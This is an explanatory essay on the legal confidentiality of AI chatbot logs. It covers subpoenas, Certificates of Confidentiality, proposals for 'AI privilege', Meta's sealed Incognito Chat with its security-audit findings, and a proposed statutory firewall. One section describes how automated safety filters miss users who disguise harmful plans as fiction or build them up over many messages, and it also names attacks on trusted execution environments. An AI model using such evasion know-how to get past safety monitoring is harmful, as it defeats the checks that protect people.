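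The researchers lost their appeal in July 2012. The First Circuit relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about confidential sources. The judges wrote that criminal investigation was "not subject to veto by academic researchers". They called the assurances in the interviewees' agreements misleading, and said no promise of confidentiality could by itself defeat a court's demand. State laws that shield journalists would not have helped either. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that these laws generally leave out academics and do not apply in federal court.

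The college did better with its own appeal, over the second set of subpoenas. The government argued that judges had no discretion over subpoenas issued under the treaty. The First Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2013), saying it would turn judges into "rubber stamps". The court checked each disputed interview against the subpoena and cut the number to be handed over from 85 to 11. One person, whom the court called "Z", had given 42 interviews covering several decades, only two of which concerned McConville.

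Judicial review therefore kept 74 interviews from the police. The other 11 were probably the ones the speakers most wanted to keep private. Like the Bureau of Mines in the 1950s, the college could offer only a promise of confidentiality. O'Neill told the court he doubted any paramilitary would have taken part without the assurances. A college spokesman told Inside Higher Ed that leaving out the legal caveat was "a shared regret and a shared responsibility".

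### Certificates of Confidentiality

Federal law has backed health researchers' promises of confidentiality since 1970. While Congress was preparing a major drug law that year, researchers testified that they would risk jail rather than name the drug users they studied. Congress responded by creating the Certificate of Confidentiality, which the health department issues to research institutions. In 1974 Congress extended the protection to mental health and alcohol research, and in 1988 to any research that collects sensitive, identifiable information.

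Until 2016, researchers had to apply for a Certificate of Confidentiality. The 21st Century Cures Act made Certificates mandatory for federally funded research and left them optional for other research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, has issued them automatically since October 2017. Nova Southeastern University told its researchers that automatic issuance covered any eligible project under way on or after December 13, 2016. The Act also ended researchers' freedom to disclose protected data voluntarily and made that data inadmissible as evidence.

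The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Research and investigations generally*, works in two layers. In everyday matters, the institution may not give identifiable data to anyone unconnected with the research unless:

- a federal, state or local law requires it, such as a rule on reporting infectious diseases;
- the participant's medical treatment makes it necessary and the participant consents;
- the participant consents for some other reason;
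- other researchers need the data and follow the federal rules on human subjects.

In a lawsuit, prosecution or legislative inquiry, the data can be disclosed only with the participant's consent. They and "all copies thereof" are permanently immune from legal process. This is clearer than the census law, which states that immunity only for the copies respondents keep. Data also count as identifiable if there is "at least a very small risk" that someone could combine them with other sources to work out who a person is. NIH's *NOT-OD-17-109* requires institutions to make sure that outside investigators who receive a copy understand that the law binds them too.

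Courts have rarely had to apply these protections. Wolf, Ram and colleagues (2024), in *Certificates of confidentiality*, describe the best-known case, *People v. Newman*, in which police wanted photographs of a methadone clinic's patients to identify a homicide suspect. Dr. Newman refused to produce them and a court held him in contempt, but he eventually won. In Kentucky, a nonprofit requested data from a study of racial fairness in sentencing, but the state's attorney general ruled that the study's Certificate forbade the release because anyone could identify people by matching the data with public records.

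Other cases protected records less well. In *North Carolina v. Bradley*, a defendant wanted research records to discredit a prosecution witness. The trial judge found the records irrelevant to the defense, but still gave them to the lawyers on both sides for use in the appeal. The appeals court later withdrew the defendant's access, but his lawyers had already seen the records. Neither court considered whether the Certificate barred disclosure. In Connecticut, a juvenile court ordered researchers to give the state identifiable data about four abused or neglected children already in its custody.

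University lawyers are partly responsible for the lack of good precedents. When they explain the law, the person requesting the data often gives up. If not, the lawyers may offer redacted data or suggest another source, such as medical records. In court they often rely on other arguments because they fear a ruling that would weaken Certificates for everyone. Their caution has protected particular studies but left judges unfamiliar with the law.

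Wolf and colleagues think the lawyers should be more confident. They argue that Congress can regulate health research as interstate commerce, and that the Supreme Court has upheld a similar privilege for state reports on dangerous roads. The protection is weakest when a defendant needs the data for a fair trial. In a rare case, courts might let a defendant's constitutional rights override a Certificate, probably after a judge had read the data privately, but a prosecutor could not use that argument.

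The evidence is encouraging but limited. The statute sets no penalty for violations, although an institution that violates it may breach the terms of its grant.

### Professional privilege and "AI privilege"

A Certificate covers a set of data regardless of what the participants talked about, whereas professional privilege covers confidential communications within a relationship, such as those between a client and a lawyer or a patient and a psychotherapist. Privilege can block a subpoena or a warrant, and it applies from the first police inquiry to the last appeal. But it usually depends on the purpose of the conversation, so a client who asks a lawyer for help committing fraud gets no protection. A client who shares the lawyer's advice with an outsider may lose the protection.

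Courts have also let a defendant's rights override several privileges, including those for doctors, therapists, spouses and rape counselors. Judges first demand strong evidence of need and often inspect the records themselves, as judges did with the Belfast tapes.

The Justice Department has subpoenaed medical data from providers of gender-affirming care for minors. Faegre Drinker's *Three District Courts Quash DOJ Subpoenas Investigating Gender-Affirming Care* (2026) reports that several district courts blocked these demands because they found no proper law enforcement purpose. On August 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed one such ruling by two votes to one, according to Mealey's *Split 9th Circuit Gives DOJ Win In Gender-Affirming Care Subpoena Dispute* (2026). The judges disagreed about the government's motives. If the clinic's files had been research data under a Certificate, its lawyers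 could have argued that motive was irrelevant.

In June 2025, soon after the preservation order in the publishers' lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the case made the need for "AI privilege" more urgent. He thought that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, but he did not suggest statutory wording.

Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that American law has no such privilege over a chatbot company's records. Courts have disagreed in *Heppner* and *Warner* about whether people who use a chatbot to prepare for litigation lose the protection the law normally gives such preparations.

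Altman's comparison is partly persuasive, because people tell chatbots about symptoms and debts that they would otherwise take to a professional, and some cannot afford one. But lawyers and doctors are licensed, owe duties to their clients and patients, and can lose their careers for betraying a confidence. A chatbot company owes users no such professional duty. People also use the same chatbot for legal trouble, recipes and homework, so lawmakers would have to protect every conversation or make someone read a conversation to decide whether it qualified.

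OpenAI also had its own interest in a privilege, which could have kept the logs from the publishers suing it. A privilege restricts what courts and investigators can demand, but OpenAI could still read users' chats, train on them and send some to the police unless lawmakers added a duty of confidentiality.

### Records that no longer exist

A company cannot hand over conversations it has already deleted. By deleting them on a fixed schedule, it can lawfully destroy them before they are subpoenaed, whereas Ethelbert Stewart threatened to destroy car manufacturers' figures after a subpoena.

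Most retention limits are less strict than they sound. OpenAI's temporary chats do not appear in a user's history, but the company may keep them for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If the roofer had asked about his undeclared earnings in a temporary chat on March 1, an investigator who came to OpenAI on April 15 would probably find nothing. If she had sent a preservation request on March 20, the company would have had to keep the conversation while she sought a warrant. A judge in a civil suit can also suspend deletion for millions of people, as the publishers' case against OpenAI showed. Christakis reports that the demand in that case grew from 20 million conversations to more than 100 million within three months.

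Companies can also keep conversations without recording who wrote them. A company that did this could find the words specified in a reverse prompt request but could not name the person who typed them. This protection is weak when people identify themselves in what they type. It also doesn't protect people while they are using the service, because the company's servers then have both the text and the user's internet address.

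### How WhatsApp's sealed chat works

Sealed processing is meant to protect that moment. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI model in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app without the company being able to read the conversation. Apple had used a similar design for some AI features since 2024, and Meta had used its own version, Private Processing, to summarize WhatsApp messages and help users write them. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call Incognito Chat the first mass-market product of its kind.

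WhatsApp's ordinary encryption works because only the two people's phones hold the keys. A large AI model cannot run on a phone, so the question has to reach a server, and the server has to decrypt it. Meta does this inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the staff who run it. A question takes the following route:

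1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by Fastly, a separate company. Fastly can see whose phone it is but cannot read the request. Meta receives the request without learning whose it is.
2. The sealed area sends back an attestation, a certificate from the hardware that identifies the exact software running inside.
3. The phone compares this with the version in a public log. If they differ, it sends nothing.
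4. If they match, the phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed area.
5. Software in the sealed area decrypts the question, Meta's Muse Spark model writes an answer, and the software encrypts the answer before it leaves.
6. The sealed area wipes the text from its memory and writes nothing to disk.

If all this works, a warrant served on Meta would produce no conversation. The company would know only that somebody had sent a request. A reverse prompt request would also fail, because Meta would have no store of prompts to search.

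### What users still have to trust

Users of ordinary encrypted messages do not have to trust the company's server to keep the text secret, but users of Incognito Chat have to trust AMD and Nvidia, whose chips create the sealed area, and the software inside it. They also have to trust Fastly not to pool its records with Meta's. Finally, they have to trust the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, because it checks the certificate and handles the text before encryption.

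Meta commissioned two outside reviews, which together listed 49 findings, according to heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reported 28, eight of them serious. One was that nothing guaranteed the hardware's certificate was recent, so an attacker could in principle reuse an old one. Another was that whoever controlled the server could have read the protected memory by supplying false versions of the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system.

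Two less serious findings concerned anonymity. The operator could have identified users by making certain changes to encryption keys. For example, if a company gives one person a unique key, every request that uses it must come from that person. Christakis and Swire report that Meta fixed all eight serious problems before release.

The second reviewer, the consultancy NCC Group, spent 115 working days on the message-summary feature. Its *Public Report* (2025) describes how another company, Cloudflare, keeps the public log of approved software. NCC Group's inspection of the source code supported Meta's statement that the system keeps nothing, but the consultancy warned that users' anonymity depended on Meta and the relay not working together.

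These reviews are better evidence than Meta's assurances, because the reviewers found real flaws and published them. But both came out in August 2025, nine months before Meta announced the chat, so they tested its foundations and not the finished product. They also tested particular versions of software that Meta continues to change. Meta argues in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that any attempt to weaken the protection must either make the system stop working or become publicly discoverable. Public discovery helps only if somebody is checking the log, and it may come after the leak.

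The hardware is harder to fix. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Some attackers infer secrets from physical side effects, such as the way a chip uses its memory. Christakis and Swire cite a recent attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker puts a device on the connection between a computer's processor and memory. A thief would find it difficult to get such a device into a data center, but Meta owns the building, so the sealed area gives the least protection against Meta itself.

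It is unclear whether a court could order a company to attack its own servers or ship an altered app. The FBI sought a similar order in 2016, when it asked a judge to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. It dropped the request after finding another way in, so the courts never settled the question.

### The cost in safety monitoring

Meta cannot read these conversations to review them, so it has moved its safety checks inside the sealed area. The model is trained to refuse some requests, such as instructions for a bomb, and to direct suicidal users to help. Separate software screens questions and answers and can also trigger a refusal. People who keep trying to get around these checks are temporarily blocked. Meta chooses the rules but learns when they have been applied only if a user reports a conversation, which sends it to the company.

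This catches less than ordinary monitoring because automated filters miss people who disguise a plan as fiction or approach it gradually over many messages, and no human can review the doubtful cases. OpenAI's reviewers considered calling the police months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but nobody at Meta could consider doing so.

The effect on reports of child abuse material may be smaller for now, because Incognito Chat accepts only text and most of Anthropic's reports come from uploaded files. If Meta adds images, it will have to decide whether software in the sealed area should report known illegal pictures. Software that can report one kind of content could report others, so adding reporting would change what users have to trust.

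Sealing conversations also protects the company, because lawsuits over violence and suicide often depend on what a chatbot maker knew about a user. A company with no access to conversations knows much less. Christakis and Swire argue that courts and regulators would have to judge how the company designed its filters, since they could no longer examine how its staff handled a case. Families could still argue that the company should have known its product was dangerous, but they would have fewer records to prove it.

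Police agencies will probably object, as they have to encrypted messaging for decades. Swire's research with other colleagues suggests that investigators lose less than they claim, because phones and online services now give them so much other evidence, such as location records and contacts. That argument is reasonable for a crime that has already happened, but weaker for a threat that someone has mentioned only to a chatbot, because there may be no other evidence of it.

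On May 8, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta stopped offering end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages, saying that few people used it. Some outside analysts suspected that police and child protection groups had pressured the company.

The secrecy has drawbacks for users as well. Incognito Chat keeps nothing after they leave, and Meta cannot use the conversations to improve its model. The roofer could ask about his weekend earnings but could not upload his bank statement, and he would have to explain his situation again if he came back the next day.

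## Would a statistical firewall work for AI conversation logs?

If users want a chatbot that remembers them, the company has to keep their conversations, and only a law can keep investigators from reading them. Lawmakers could borrow much of that law from census confidentiality rules, but probably not the absolute ban on investigators' access. The ban makes sense when police have no suspect and demand the conversations of thousands of people, but it works badly when they have strong evidence that one person committed a murder and want to read what that person typed.

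### How an AI company differs from a statistics office

The Census Bureau can operate under a ban on nonstatistical uses because it collects answers only to make statistics. An AI company uses the same conversation to answer the user, remember the user in later conversations, train its next model and decide whether to close the user's account. If Congress limited the company to statistical purposes, the company could not legally operate the chatbot.

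Lawmakers could name a permitted purpose other than statistics. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that companies should use conversations only to produce replies. They accept checks for abuse if the company discloses its standards, and they expect it to justify any other use. They acknowledge that this is their own value judgment, not a norm they observed among users. Under this principle, the barrier would separate the company that serves the user from the officials who make decisions about him.

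It is unfair to force someone to answer a census and then use her answers to prosecute her, but the roofer chose to type, and no rule can change that. The law professor Ira Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that private diaries have no privilege either, however intimate they are.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candor still applies to AI conversation logs, since Congress protects volunteers in health research so that they will answer honestly. But few people in government would defend it. When large firms stopped reporting around 1961, the census director could tell other departments what they were losing. If people stop confiding in chatbots, no agency's statistics get worse, so no official has their own reason to fight to keep the logs confidential.

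One advantage of private custody is that a president cannot dismiss the head of an AI company, whereas Roosevelt forced out the census director who had blocked access to the returns. But a company may want government contracts, and it can rewrite its privacy policy at any time. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the federal government that reportedly arose partly because the company wanted to keep its products out of mass domestic surveillance. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged afterward, so resisting can also be good for business. A statute could put AI staff under the same personal duty of confidentiality as sworn census employees, but it could not remove the commercial pressure on their employer.

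A census produces tables, so its staff can separate names from answers early and destroy the names, as the German court required in 1983. A chatbot replies to one person, and its replies improve as the company keeps more information about that person. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* argues that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory and connected tools, also make its records easier to search and demand. Robbins suggests short default retention periods and separate consent before companies train on sensitive conversations. Those rules would help people who never change their settings, but companies would still hold records worth demanding on users who turn memory on.

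Unlike census clerks, AI companies also look for dangerous users. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT over several months how he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI in May 2026. Local police then learned that he had been sending the woman anonymous texts, and he pleaded guilty in August. An absolute ban on sharing logs with the state would have prevented OpenAI's reviewers from reporting him. Lawmakers could add an emergency exception, but it would help only if someone kept reading private conversations.

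Copies of chats are harder to control than the census forms that firms kept in their files, which Congress protected in 1962. Most people carry their chat history on a phone, and Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that chats often end up in criminal cases because suspects let officers look through their phones, which he said they shouldn't do. Congress could protect these copies too, but people can paste anything into a chatbot, whereas a census form held only answers to the bureau's questions. Robbins warns that people could shield sensitive documents from legal demands by running them through an AI system. To prevent that, the law would have to protect the conversation but leave the original document open to those demands.

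Census records and AI conversation logs differ most importantly in what they can prove. Edward Goldfield of the Census Bureau could tell antitrust investigators to send companies their own questionnaire because the investigators had the power to demand the same facts, so census secrecy hindered them little. A questionnaire won't reveal what a suspect was thinking on the night of a crime, but a chat log might. The Missouri student whose phone police searched over damaged cars had asked ChatGPT at about 3:47 that morning whether "they" could know it was him.

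Logs are not always that clear. Federal prosecutors allege that the defendant in a Los Angeles wildfire case asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. A prosecutor could read the question as an attempt to prepare an excuse, and a defense lawyer as a sign that the fire was an accident. Still, logs will often be the best evidence of intent, and no wording of the law can remove that problem. Logs are valuable to the police because people are frank in them, and that frankness is also the reason for lawmakers to protect them.

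### What a log firewall would require

Congress could write a firewall for conversation logs in nine clauses, each of which responds to a failure in the historical or recent record.

1. Scope. The law covers prompts, answers, uploaded files, account data and whatever the company infers about a user, for every AI service open to the public. It also covers counts made from conversations. In 1909 Congress protected factories' census answers and left out households, and nobody can be sure whether the Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers chatbots.
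2. Permitted uses. The company may use conversations to answer the user, run the service safely and compile statistics. It needs separate consent for training or advertising. It may not prepare counts for police, immigration or intelligence agencies, and it must publish any table it gives to another public body. In 1942 the army planned the removal of Japanese Americans with block counts that named nobody.
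3. Barred recipients. No agency that investigates, taxes, prosecutes or deports people may request or use a conversation except through a gateway. Before 1929 the census director could release population records at his discretion, and draft boards and tax officials received them.
4. Copies. The same protection applies to the copy on a phone, in a printout or at another agency. Consent to a phone search does not extend to chats unless the person gives it in writing after a chance to talk to a lawyer. An agency that obtains a copy unlawfully must destroy it and may not follow up leads from it. The Federal Trade Commission got around census secrecy by subpoenaing firms' own copies, and a ban on further sharing did not take back the addresses that immigration officers already had.
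5. Gateways. Police may obtain a named person's conversations with a warrant, for a crime that carries at least three years in prison. Each warrant covers one person and only the dates and subjects that a judge approves. Companies may warn the police of a danger to life and must report child abuse images, as now. Users may release their own conversations. Immigration officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million taxpayers through a gateway that Congress had written for criminal investigations.
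6. Penalties. The official who makes an unlawful request faces the same punishment as the employee who grants it. The user can sue both, and courts must exclude the evidence. The census law punishes only the person who discloses, and the Stored Communications Act does not require courts to exclude anything.
7. Audit. Companies and agencies keep separate records of each request, and an auditor who answers to the courts compares them. During the Second World War, agencies were supposed to copy some of their requests to an official in the Bureau of the Budget, and they often did not.
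8. Publication. Four times a year the auditor publishes how many requests each agency made, for which crimes, and how many accounts they affected. Users learn of a request within a year unless a judge extends the delay. The Treasury's list of Japanese Americans in Washington stayed secret for 64 years.
9. Repeal. A later law weakens the protection only if it names this one. Any change applies only to conversations that begin after it takes effect, and a wartime suspension ends after six months unless Congress votes again. In 1942 Congress opened answers that people had given two years earlier under a promise of secrecy.

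The exception for danger needs more detailed rules because companies apply it without a judge. Cheon and colleagues compared American rules on when therapists, health providers and email companies may break confidentiality to prevent harm. They would let a company report a user only to prevent serious harm to life or physical safety, and only after a person had reviewed the facts. The company would have to publish in advance which facts count, and hand over no more than the police need. Normally the danger should also be imminent and the target identifiable, but they would make an exception when the user has plainly made preparations, such as getting a weapon, without setting a date.

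Current policies fall well short of a statistical firewall. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American companies. Only OpenAI both limited its reports to threats to life or safety and stated that people decide whether to report. That finding holds only if OpenAI's safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy, which allows wider sharing. None of the six companies stated whether it would tell users afterward that it had reported them.

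They also recommend separate limits on using a reported conversation to punish someone for what they wrote in it. Congress has similarly barred prosecutors from using drug treatment records against a patient without her consent or a court order. Under a similar rule for chats, deputies could still have visited the woman who threatened a Florida sheriff's office in her chats with Claude, but prosecutors would have needed a judge's permission before charging her for the messages alone.

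Reverse prompt requests need their own procedure because the police cannot name a suspect in the warrant. The law professor Paul Ohm has proposed rules for reverse searches that add judicial oversight and cap the number of people a company may identify. For chatbots, a judge could first order the company to report only how many accounts match. If more than five did, the police would get no names and would have to describe the prompt more precisely. Any cap is arbitrary, but the child abuse investigators who asked about prompts involving Sherlock Holmes and a *Star Trek* character would easily have met a limit of five.

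The ninth clause is the weakest, since Congress cannot bind a later Congress. Legislators in a crisis could repeal the whole law with one amendment. The clause would at least make them do it openly, and the need for a public vote held off the Roosevelt administration for more than two years. Limiting changes to new conversations would help protect older ones if legislators kept that rule, but prompt deletion is the only protection that works even if they repeal it.

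### Four requests after a fire

Suppose someone burns down a warehouse in Dayton, Ohio, during a strike, and a night watchman dies. Detectives suspect a fired foreman and ask an AI company for his chats. They also want to know who else asked a chatbot how to disable the warehouse's make of sprinkler. An intelligence agency suspects foreign saboteurs and wants the conversations of every user in one foreign province. The police chief asks how many accounts in each city district have been discussing the strike.

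| Request | Present US law | Absolute census-type bar | Bar with British-type gateways | Warrant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foreman's chats | Warrant | Refused | Company may hand them over without a judge, and a court can order it to | Warrant |
| Everyone who asked about the sprinklers | Unsettled, but a judge may approve it | Refused | Company may hand over the names, with no limit on how many | Depends on how a judge reads "probable cause" |
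| All users in the foreign province | No authority for a blanket demand, but agencies can target individual foreigners there | Refused | Company may hand over everything | Refused, if the rule protects foreigners |
| Strike discussions by district | Company may supply the counts | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed without a warrant |

The absolute bar applies most strictly to the request about the foreman, against whom the police may have a good case, and does little to stop the table of strikers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A British-type law would permit all four requests. The statistics office in London has refused to hand over records without a court order, but AI users would have the same protection only if each company adopted that policy and kept to it.

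A warrant-only rule works well in the foreman's case, but it leaves the sprinkler case to judges, who disagree. The Congressional Research Service reports that one federal appeals court held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", which allows the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court's June decision on location data did not settle the matter.

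Under the nine clauses, a judge could approve a warrant for the foreman's chats, perhaps limited to the month before the fire and to the warehouse. If 41 accounts had asked about the sprinklers, the detectives would learn only that number. They might try again with accounts that had also mentioned the warehouse, find two, and get those names. If the arsonist was among the 41 but had never mentioned the warehouse, the law would protect him, which is a real drawback. The intelligence agency and the police chief would get nothing.

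The law would protect the roofer less than he might expect. Tax evasion carries up to five years in prison, so an investigator with good evidence against him could still get a warrant for his chats. But she couldn't find him by asking for everyone who had mentioned cash from weekend jobs. Congress could protect him fully by limiting the gateway to violent crimes, but that would also protect executives who plan frauds with a chatbot.

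### Who should be able to read the logs?

The EFF thinks the Constitution already provides the answer, which is to "get a warrant". This rule has strong advantages because judges know how to apply it, it already protects letters and email, and it lets police investigate a suspect without giving chatbots a special status. The EFF's position is also stricter than the warrant-only column suggests, because the EFF considers many bulk and reverse demands unconstitutional. It asks companies to fight such demands in court, warn users before complying, and publish how many bulk orders they receive.

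The EFF is probably right when there is a named suspect. But the Fourth Amendment does not restrict what a company volunteers to the police, and it does not cover counts that name nobody. No statute would bind companies to the three promises the EFF wants, so they could abandon them.

The case for freer access starts from the old principle that the public "has a right to every man's evidence", which Robbins quotes from the Supreme Court. In the June case, Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the bank robbery defendant had no expectation of privacy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If his view had prevailed, the Constitution might not have required a warrant for chat logs either.

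The best practical argument for access to conversation logs is that some crimes leave no other evidence. The request to OpenAI in the child abuse case is the clearest example. Abdalla, writing for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition concerned with privacy and free expression, calls that request appropriately scoped and credits it with helping to solve a disturbing case. She also warns that police could misuse the technique. Her example supports access under a narrow limit such as the five-account cap, which would have allowed the request, but it doesn't support a request that returns 3,000 names.

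Others think the companies themselves should have to act. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Lior (2026) argues that AI companies should have a narrow duty to protect or warn people whom a user threatens. By her count, 29 American states require therapists to do this and another 17 permit it. She thinks the duty would be less of a problem for AI companies than for therapists, who must break a professional confidence to give a warning. Her evidence includes a father's lawsuit against Google over his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and nobody restricted it.

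Her comparison with therapists would be weaker if Congress adopted a firewall, because AI companies would then owe their users confidentiality too. She also concedes that a broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring to avoid learning of threats, though she expects courts to punish willful blindness. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab raises a more basic problem. Professional threat assessors look at a person's history, access to weapons and state of mind, but a company sees only what the person typed. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and had seized guns from the home, which the lawful owner had petitioned to get back.

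Diab discusses a compromise in which companies would report to an independent office of trained assessors, much as Canadian banks report suspicious payments to a financial intelligence center. He doubts it would solve the problem, because companies would still have to scan everybody's conversations and the assessors would still see only fragments. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and mental health experts. An independent office would still suit a firewall, since its staff could dismiss reports about people who were joking or writing fiction before the police saw any names. Allowing companies to report to such an office seems safer than requiring them to report and punishing them only for failing to do so.

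Altman has asked for an AI privilege. Roth and Wexler make the more careful argument in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*. Public defenders in San Francisco have risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases, and some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer at all and turn to chatbots. Courts already extend attorney-client privilege to outsiders, such as interpreters or accountants, whose help a client needs to get legal advice. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to a client who used a chatbot to organize the facts for a meeting with her lawyer. They think prosecutors should still be able to obtain a suspect's questions about how to hide a crime.

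This privilege would be narrow enough to exist alongside a firewall, which would keep most conversations from officials. The privilege would keep a few conversations from everyone, including opponents in a lawsuit. Robbins rejects privilege and, instead of Altman's broader version, would prefer a statute on confidentiality for sensitive uses such as mental health support, with public reports, independent audits and enforceable remedies. His proposal is close to a limited firewall.

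No known organization argues for an absolute, census-type bar on access to chat logs. The best argument for one is Justice Hugo Black's in the St. Regis case, that a promise of secrecy means little unless it binds the agencies that tax and investigate. An absolute bar is also easy to defend against pressure, as Goldfield found, because no official can agree to a request, whereas each gateway lets someone do so.

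Even so, the bar would probably not last. If a murderer's confession had sat unread on a company's server, that single case might be enough for opponents to persuade a frightened legislature to repeal the whole law, including the parts that protect everyone else. Census secrecy has faced less of this pressure because census forms almost never contain confessions.

### Evidence that nobody could use

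Even a law with gateways would block some evidence, though so far perhaps less than the publicity about chat logs suggests. The Post found 12 court cases over two years that cited them. That figure understates how often police and civil litigants obtain chat logs, because neither has to present everything they collect. Officers often get chats from phones, so the clause on copies would probably block more of their evidence than the clause on barred recipients.

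Roth and Wexler mention a theory that could, in principle, reduce the loss of evidence. It holds that a client would never have made the damaging statement to her lawyer without secrecy, so a court loses nothing by excluding it. The theory doesn't yet work for chatbots. People already type damaging statements without legal protection, often because they don't know that the police can read them.

Some of the lost evidence would help people accused of crimes. If the foreman's own chats show that he was at home asking about a recipe when the fire began, he can release them, because users control access to their chats. He would have a much harder time getting the chats of a stranger who told a chatbot that he had set the fire. American prosecutors must give the defense favorable evidence that the government holds, but they cannot hand over the stranger's chats if the police cannot get them.

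Lawmakers could give defendants the same search that the police have. The company would count the accounts that had described details of the fire known only to the arsonist. A judge would read the few matches in private, as judges already do with some privileged records, and release whatever the defense needed. But an innocent defendant would have to know what to look for, and a company that deletes logs quickly might have destroyed the conversation by then.

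Another objection is that a firewall would mainly protect AI companies. The law professor Peter Swire told Quartz (*Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*) that companies always prefer rules that shield them from liability. OpenAI could cite users' privacy to refuse conversations to a grieving family, a newspaper or a regulator. Congress could prevent this by giving the right to confidentiality to the user. The company would have to hand over a conversation if the user, or her estate after her death, asked for it, and could not withhold it from a court examining the company's conduct. Researchers and regulators could get samples with names removed, under a judge's supervision. If the user killed the people whose families are suing, her estate might not want to help them, so a judge would need the power to decide whether to release the conversations.

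Opponents in civil cases would also keep some access. In a Michigan dispute described by the Post, a tire salesman sued by his former employer had asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could recover deleted messages. The judge relied on his chatbot conversations in finding that he had deliberately withheld information. The reasons for a firewall against the state don't justify protecting him from this, provided the employer cannot pass the chats to the police. Opponents would have to ask the user for the relevant chats and could not search the AI company's servers.

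Finally, criminals might move to whichever service the law protects best. If the same rules covered all chatbots open to the public, no ordinary service would offer more legal protection than another, and a suspect on any of them would still risk a warrant. Careful criminals can already use a sealed service, or run a downloaded model on their own computer, where no company keeps a log. To stop them, Congress would have to ban those products for everyone.

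Most people whom investigators catch through chat logs are not careful. The Missouri student typed his questions into an ordinary account and then let the police search his phone. Nobody has measured how many suspects would switch services if a firewall became law, but publicity about arrests probably gives them a stronger reason to leave ordinary services than a firewall would.
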